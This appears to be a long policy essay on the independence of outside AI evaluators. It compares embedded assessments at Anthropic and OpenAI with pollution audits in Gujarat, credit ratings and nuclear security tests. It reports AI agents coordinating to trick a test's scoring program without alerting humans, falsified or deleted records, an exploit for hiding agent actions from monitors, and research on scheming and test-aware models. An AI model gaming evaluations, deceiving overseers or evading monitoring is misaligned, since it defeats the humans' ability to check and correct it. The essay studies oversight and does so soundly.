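The investigators' findings are a better defence of their work than their praise for OpenAI. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, it said all the evidence suggested that its models were fixated on finding a solution to the test. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed less interested in stealing answers than in learning how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A scan of all the transcripts found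 at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

A review designed only to reassure the public would probably not have produced these results. The critics' complaint about the review's scope is much stronger. The team had most of the evidence about what the agents did during one week in July, but it could not investigate why they did it or whether OpenAI should have prevented it, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of those questions.

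### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. Mikita Balesni says he also worked on the incident. Jasmine Wang had signed a petition for slower development of advanced AI.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security team had called the three in during September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of OpenAI's models. It saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the researcher on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI dismissed them a week later.

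Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking secrets, which he denies.

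Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, it referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in a public letter, and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not say what information they had mishandled, and its statement did not address the complaint that they had received nothing in writing.

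By late October the central claims on both sides remained unverified. OpenAI had published no evidence of a leak, and METR had declined to comment. The researchers had not shown that OpenAI fired them for their views on safety, a claim Korbak presents as his belief. The disappearing messages don't show which side is right, since people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. It is also possible that the three broke a rule and that OpenAI was quicker to punish them because they were troublesome.

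### What a reviewer learns from staff

The firings could weaken later reviews whichever account is true, because outside investigators depend heavily on conversations with company staff. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put together the data it gave them. Without those explanations, they would have had trouble knowing what to request next. One researcher helped them check almost 19 million further entries from the server that hosted the message board and confirm that they did not look like deliberate communication.

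Staff also volunteered information beyond the agreed questions. Several said that the models had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. A nervous employee might never have mentioned this. The team's terms did not allow it to pursue the lead, but a later investigator could.

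Employees can usually withhold information from a reviewer without lying, by answering only the exact question or referring everything to the legal department. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the dismissed researchers wrote in their letter that the firings were already chilling the company's open culture. They have an obvious interest in saying this, and OpenAI says it encourages critical debate. But an employee who knows that METR's main contact lost his job, and doesn't know exactly why, has good reason to be cautious.

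OpenAI has secrets to protect, and an employee could use a safety review as cover for leaking them. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The Associated Press (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Leaving individual employees to decide what is too sensitive to share is risky for them and for the company.

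### Proposed safeguards

Some critics want AI incidents handled like plane crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and publish its findings without the airline's approval. An investigator of AI incidents with similar powers could have chosen its own dates and questions without worrying about whether it would be invited back.

Such powers would require a law that defines which incidents are serious enough to trigger an investigation. Investigators could use the powers only after somebody noticed an incident, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to this one until a week after the attack had ended. A legal right to the records also would not restore entries that agents had falsified or deleted.

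METR itself had called for deeper investigations shortly before this one began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. It said these researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

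This would address the biggest gap in the Hugging Face review, which is why the agents behaved as they did. But the company would still have to agree, and training methods are among its most closely guarded secrets. The right to run the models would also have been useless in this case unless OpenAI restored access to the model it had locked away. A company could agree in advance to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and let investigators test it under supervision.

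The third proposal is to protect employees who talk to reviewers. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, according to the newsletter thezvi. A public letter from evaluators calls for protection from retaliation. Clear rules would help honest employees most, since they could speak freely about anything not on a list of secrets. But the company could make that list long enough to keep reviewers from the facts they most need.

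A ban on retaliation also does little when an employer and employee disagree about why the employee lost their job. OpenAI denies that it retaliated against anyone, so a ban would not by itself have protected Korbak. He would also have needed written reasons for his dismissal and someone outside OpenAI with the authority to examine the evidence behind them.

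## Pollution auditors in Gujarat paid by the plants they check

METR refused OpenAI's money, but OpenAI still chose it and could decide whether to invite it back. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, polluting plants chose and paid their auditors. From 2009 to 2011, four economists ran an experiment there that provides the best evidence of how this arrangement affects auditors' results and whether changing it helps.

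### The original system

In 1995 farmers took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds evaluations of public programmes and helped pay for the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring the more polluting plants to have an outside audit every year, on top of inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

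The scheme had several safeguards against lenient auditors. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the plant still picked the auditor, paid the fee and could hire someone else next time.

Plants also paid their auditors very little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants under this system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At the price plants paid, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

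Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, arguing that the board never used the reports. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to stop letting the data "collect dust", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### The experiment

The researchers designed the experiment with the board. They studied all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private audit firms. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones.

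Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and tested for the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

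Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants audited under the old rules, to see how much their auditors were misreporting. The auditors did not know this would happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at 408 plants across both groups, including some that had not filed an audit. Around 30 per cent of plants filed nothing in any one year, and a survey limited to plants that filed could have missed some of the worst polluters.

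### Readings just under the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerned particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported 73 per cent of plants as emitting between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, and 7 per cent as exceeding it. The re-checks found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

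The re-checks did not show the audits' cluster of readings just under the limit, so plants spending exactly enough on filters to stay legal can't explain it. The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the audits did, and an auditor trying only to please its clients would have had no reason to make those plants look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down numbers just inside the limit because this was cheaper than measuring.

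Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39 per cent of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

The improvement did not come from the new system attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

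### What the plants did

Plants under the new rules had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution and the increase in the share of readings within the legal limits were both too small to distinguish from chance.

The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the plant was less than 50 per cent over. Accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had punished nobody.

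The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that these readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also dirty. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes the result as a 28 per cent cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, whereas the paper reports it in standard deviations.

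### The auditor's choice

An example with invented numbers shows why the old system rewarded false reports. An auditor finds that a plant is over the pollution limit. If the auditor reports this, the plant will hire someone else next year. If the auditor instead reports a reading within the limit, it keeps the client, which is worth 20,000 rupees in future profit. A re-check would expose the lie, and the auditor would lose its certificate, a loss of 60,000 rupees.

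The auditor lies because it gains 20,000 rupees by doing so. With a 1 per cent chance of a re-check, the expected cost of lying is 1 per cent of 60,000 rupees, or 600 rupees.

Raising the chance of a re-check to 20 per cent increases the expected cost to 12,000 rupees. That is still less than 20,000, so the auditor still lies. If re-checks were the only change, they would have to cover more than a third of readings before the auditor earned more by reporting honestly.

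Under random assignment, the plant can no longer choose whether to rehire the auditor, so the auditor gains nothing by lying to please it. Even an expected cost of lying of 600 rupees is then enough to make the auditor tell the truth.

However, the plant can reverse this incentive with a bribe. If it offers 5,000 rupees and the chance of a re-check is only 1 per cent, the auditor does better by lying. At 20 per cent, the expected cost of lying is 12,000 rupees, which exceeds the bribe, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly. A fee too low to cover laboratory tests also rewards lying, because the auditor saves money by inventing the readings. Duflo and colleagues therefore regard the changes as complementary and doubt that some of them would work alone.

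### Limits of the evidence

The experiment can't confirm that reasoning, because it tested the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution under the new rules did jump at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing, so something else could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent re-check.

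The test also lasted only two years, which gave the auditors little time to get to know the college staff who checked them. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and staff might eventually collude.

Pollution is also unusually easy to re-check. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are nearly always lower than the re-checks is either dishonest or incompetent. Many other reviews depend on judgement. Two able accountants can disagree about whether a company will recover its debts, and a second opinion doesn't show which of them is biased. Proposals to pay for AI assessments from a pooled fund face the same difficulty. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, nevertheless cites the Gujarat result in arguing that companies should not choose or pay their auditors.

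Somebody also has to run the pool honestly. In the experiment, the researchers ran it, and they had no stake in any plant's results. A permanent administrator who assigned auditors by hand could take bribes from plants to send them lenient ones. A random draw prevents that, but whoever decides which auditors are eligible could still exclude strict ones.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat kept part of the reform. The board's leadership approved the changes in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the scheme, did not approve them until 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, plants have paid a fixed price for audits and software has assigned auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant.

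J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required a second check of auditors' work. But 3ie found that on-site re-checks had still not started in 2019, and that board officials were only scrutinising the auditors' reports. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie thought that shortages of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

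The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, made the next outside check. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, confirms that the board was still assigning auditors every year. It also compares audit reports covering 26 plants with data from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors, and describes mismatches. Emissions may have changed between measurements, so the mismatches do not prove that auditors lied. Prompt re-checks would have made it much easier to tell whether they had.

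The CAG also complained that the public could not see the audit reports, and the state government replied that it would consider publishing them. The board was badly short of staff. In 2018 the government had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, although the board had far more plants to supervise than before.

Gujarat therefore stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors, but by 2019 it had not introduced the re-checks that made bribery risky. In the invented example, an auditor under these rules might still take a bribe of 5,000 rupees. The experiment can't show how common such bribes are or how accurate the audits have become, because it never tested random assignment without re-checks.

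Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered schemes like Gujarat's, but by 2019 neither had changed its rules, and plants there only had to certify their own compliance. India introduced national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. They provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

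### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A bank that bundles mortgages into bonds pays an agency to rate them, and can switch to a rival it expects to rate them higher. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

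After the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that an independent body should assign agencies to rate such bonds. Congress included a version of this in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to study the idea and then create an assignment system unless it found that an alternative would serve investors better, according to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* by the law firm Chapman and Cutler. In December 2012 the SEC's staff set out three options, including assignment, and recommended a roundtable on them, according to Orrick, another law firm. The SEC held it in May 2013 but did not adopt the assignment system.

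The Act had left the SEC free to choose something else, and there were serious arguments against assignment. An agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to improve its methods. Investors might also assume that the government approves of ratings from an assigned agency, and do less of their own checking. In Gujarat, re-checks gave assigned auditors a reason to work carefully, but nobody can re-measure a rating ten days later, because it is a forecast, and years may pass before defaults show whether it was too generous. The case against assignment is weak in relying on competition. While issuers choose the agency, competition can reward generous ratings as well as accurate ones, and it did not keep ratings reliable before the crisis.

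## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, much as polluting plants in Gujarat once chose their own auditors. In autumn 2026 both companies agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside the developer with some of the access employees have. This access should make it harder for a company to withhold information, but it could also make capture more likely, because the evaluators have more access to lose.

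### Access by invitation

Before these agreements, evaluators mostly saw what companies chose to show them. METR has tested AI models since March 2023, starting with GPT-4 and Claude, and its *Featured Research* labels nearly all of this work "Partnership". The exceptions are the DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems that anyone can download. METR called its early arrangements informal and said evaluators needed formal commitments on access, which it did not yet have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes outside assessment as work the company invites experts to do.

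In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. This access was generous by the standards of the time, but METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to manipulate the review. The evidence came from Anthropic, so a dishonest company could have left out anything that weakened its case.

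Tests of new models came with tighter limits. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and got access to several versions of the model, including one that showed its raw chain of thought. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because METR had seen sensitive information. Lawyers can check a post for secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's image, should have a veto.

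Government testers had trouble too. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK government's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and review non-public evidence about how well the company could control its agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but had no editorial control.

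These terms protected METR's conclusions better than the evidence for them. METR could have written that a company's monitoring was weak while the company withheld the log that proved it, leaving readers to trust METR. METR did state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR and Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed on the premises.

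CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose these redactions on their own. They said they expected more openness in future. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

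### Has dependence made METR lenient?

The best evidence against capture is METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report. METR (2026) found that the section on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration.

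Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. METR's criticism evidently did not stop Anthropic from inviting it, which is a good sign. But pointing out a weak argument in a risk report does a company fairly little harm, at least compared with a finding that ought to delay a product. METR has also admitted that concern about future invitations influenced its report on the Hugging Face attack.

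A second evaluator would be a weaker check on METR's results than an unconnected one normally is, because it would need the same access from the same company and would soon want to be invited back too.

### Money and other ties

METR has gone further than most auditors in removing the financial motive. It says it is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

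METR accepts a significant amount of free model use, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It has enough money that it could probably buy much of this itself. Its dependence on developers for access to unreleased models is more serious, because it could not buy that access at any price.

Other evaluators have closer ties to developers. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid private consultants for some outside testing, but that their pay did not depend on what they found. Such consultants can still face pressure, because the developer can hire someone else next time, as plants in Gujarat could with their auditors.

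Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has also worked with OpenAI as a research partner. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the two developed tests for "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They then stress-tested a training method that cut the o3 model's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a range of tests. The announcement reports that rare but serious failures remained, and that models may have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested.

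Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a further assessment for OpenAI, of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Apollo therefore knows the subject and OpenAI well, which is a good reason to choose it. But if OpenAI still uses the training method it and Apollo studied together, Apollo will partly be judging its own work.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match him and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

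OpenAI then published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles was that the company should have time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could exploit, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that the company broke its own safety rules.

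Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic, so it has an interest in Anthropic's success. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust their reports. He is right, so Anthropic would have done better to choose a more independent evaluator first.

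The pledges left the details to private negotiation. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Possible precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

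Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

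Neither reply really contradicts the sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company can control a report's most important passages without asking to approve the whole report. Reuters also saw an existing contract with a common business clause that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

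On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to its internal tools and systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

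METR is also allowed to describe the kind of information removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This right is valuable because the exceptions could still cover important facts. For instance, if a new model reasoned in a form people could not read, that would be both an architecture secret and a serious safety problem. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed something relevant.

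METR was the only evaluator working on these terms. Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. The lowest tier is a weak safeguard because the public can learn very little from a series of favourable reviews if Anthropic can block unfavourable ones.

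Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But banks cannot refuse inspectors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's staff will also work beside Anthropic's safety researchers and may gradually come to share their view of the risks.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It divided the work among four organisations.

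Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to look for "subversion", meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developers' intentions. It will test four of OpenAI's claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that tough tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good claims to test because each could be false.

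METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

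Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two organizations plan another eight weeks or so of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. The newsletter thezvi comments that this looks a lot like contract work. It is certainly closer to advice than to adversarial review. The newsletter also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but investigating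 a company that might buy it is awkward.

The table compares the five engagements whose terms are clearest. "Not reported" means that news coverage of the agreements did not give the term.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment by the company** | None, under METR's policy; free model use | Not reported | None, under METR's policy; free model use | Not reported | Not reported |
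| **Size and length** | Six people; length not reported | Six people for four months | One training run; second assessment under discussion | Six weeks; about eight more planned | Not reported |
| **Access to systems** | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Selected models, alignment tests and results | Model internals during training |
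| **Who picks the staff they talk to** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | OpenAI approves them | Subject to agreed access | OpenAI approves them | Not reported |
| **Right to publish** | Without prior approval | Two reports, after redaction | After redaction | After redaction; nothing on internal-only models | After redaction; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| **What the company may remove** | Customer data, privileged material, some architecture details | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

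OpenAI also has more say over the evaluators' teams than the table shows. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member. It also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property. Some exceptions of this kind are unavoidable, but these are broad enough to cover almost anything a company would want to withhold.

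The rules on redaction are better. According to Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it could not answer. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions after their work at OpenAI in the summer.

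### What employees can tell an evaluator

The most restrictive terms limit Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can speak freely only with those whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a republished NPR report.

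Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's account as a finding.

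There is a reasonable argument for attestation, since employees misremember things or know only part of a story, and it lets the company correct mistakes before publication. It also puts OpenAI on record, so a false attestation could be very embarrassing later. But a request for attestation may reveal who talked. If only three people knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI could work out the likely source without asking Apollo for a name. After the dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn, few employees are likely to take that risk.

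Anthropic has taken the opposite approach and encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Employees may be less open in practice if they are reluctant to embarrass the company, but they do not have to persuade Anthropic to add them to a list before speaking to METR.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI has not kept its promise of "employee-like access" in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in the NPR report that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

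Two of the dismissed researchers agree with her. Mikita Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all when Altman had already publicly committed. Tomek Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly. Both have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support them on this point.

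A larger gap, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can assess Anthropic's practices and incidents, but its work at OpenAI covers how models behaved in one training run. These agreements still would not let outsiders examine how OpenAI handled another incident like the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's defence is that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns. This defence has some merit, because an evaluator and a company that have never worked together need to find out which records exist and which secrets need protection. The terms have also improved since the summer, when evaluators at OpenAI could not disclose redactions.

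Some critics accept the point about pilots. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. Nathan Calvin called METR's part extremely narrow but still thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step towards broader ones. But the defence is less convincing because Anthropic had signed an agreement a month earlier that gave METR wide access and a right to publish, despite the lack of industry standards.

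The second round will show whether OpenAI is serious about outside evaluation. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and METR has not yet agreed on the scope of its second assessment. Both therefore have to produce their first findings while negotiating with OpenAI over their next assignment, which might tempt an evaluator to soften its findings.

### Can six people cover an AI company?

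Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they cannot. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he responds to Anthropic's comparison with banking by noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow decades of established practice. Employee-level access also brings an employee's volume of paperwork, and Krell expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews and incident reports, leaving important things unread. In his experience, auditors of large systems find real faults in the parts they have time to examine, and clients treat the result as assurance about the whole system.

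Others in the same industry were more enthusiastic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement the best news he had seen all week and said companies rarely volunteer for such scrutiny. He and Krell do not disagree much, since Krell would also rather have the six researchers than not. Krell's objection applies equally to Apollo's team of six at OpenAI, which has only four months.

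METR could not easily send many more people, because it was also working at OpenAI and its website listed about 25 technical staff in late November. New money will allow it to hire, but the people who understand advanced AI well enough to investigate these companies are often people the companies want to hire too. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to be agreeable, regardless of who pays their salary now. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Longer waits before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would weaken the incentive to be agreeable, but would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

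Six people who can open any file and choose their own samples may learn more than sixty who receive a prepared selection, because the company cannot predict where the six will look. This is the strongest argument for Anthropic's arrangement, but it fails if the team spends its time reading whatever the company sends. METR would help readers by publishing which parts of Anthropic it did not examine, as Apollo has promised to do for the questions it cannot assess at OpenAI.

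## Mock attacks on US nuclear plants

Even a reviewer with full access can run a test that the body under review is almost certain to pass. The United States has used mock attacks to test security at its nuclear plants since the 1980s, and inspectors have documented in unusual detail how the test conditions favoured the defenders.

### How a mock attack works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, calls the tests force-on-force exercises. A team posing as terrorists tries to reach equipment whose destruction would damage the reactor core or the stored fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop it. The "design basis threat" limits what the team can do. This is the NRC's largely secret description of the attack a plant must be able to defeat, and it covers the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics.

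The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the plant, studied its defences and played out attacks on a model of the site. Special operations troops helped them write scenarios aimed at possible weak points. On a later visit, the mock attackers carried out the scenarios with simulated weapons while a separate team of guards protected the real plant.

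The inspectors then put each exercise in one of four categories. It was "effective" if the guards carried out their protective strategy properly, and "ineffective" if they did not. It was "marginal" if the guards prevented the worst outcome but the attackers destroyed some of their target equipment, and "indeterminate" if an anomaly, such as poor control by the referees, spoiled the exercise. The NRC tested each plant every three years.

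### The exercises of the 1990s

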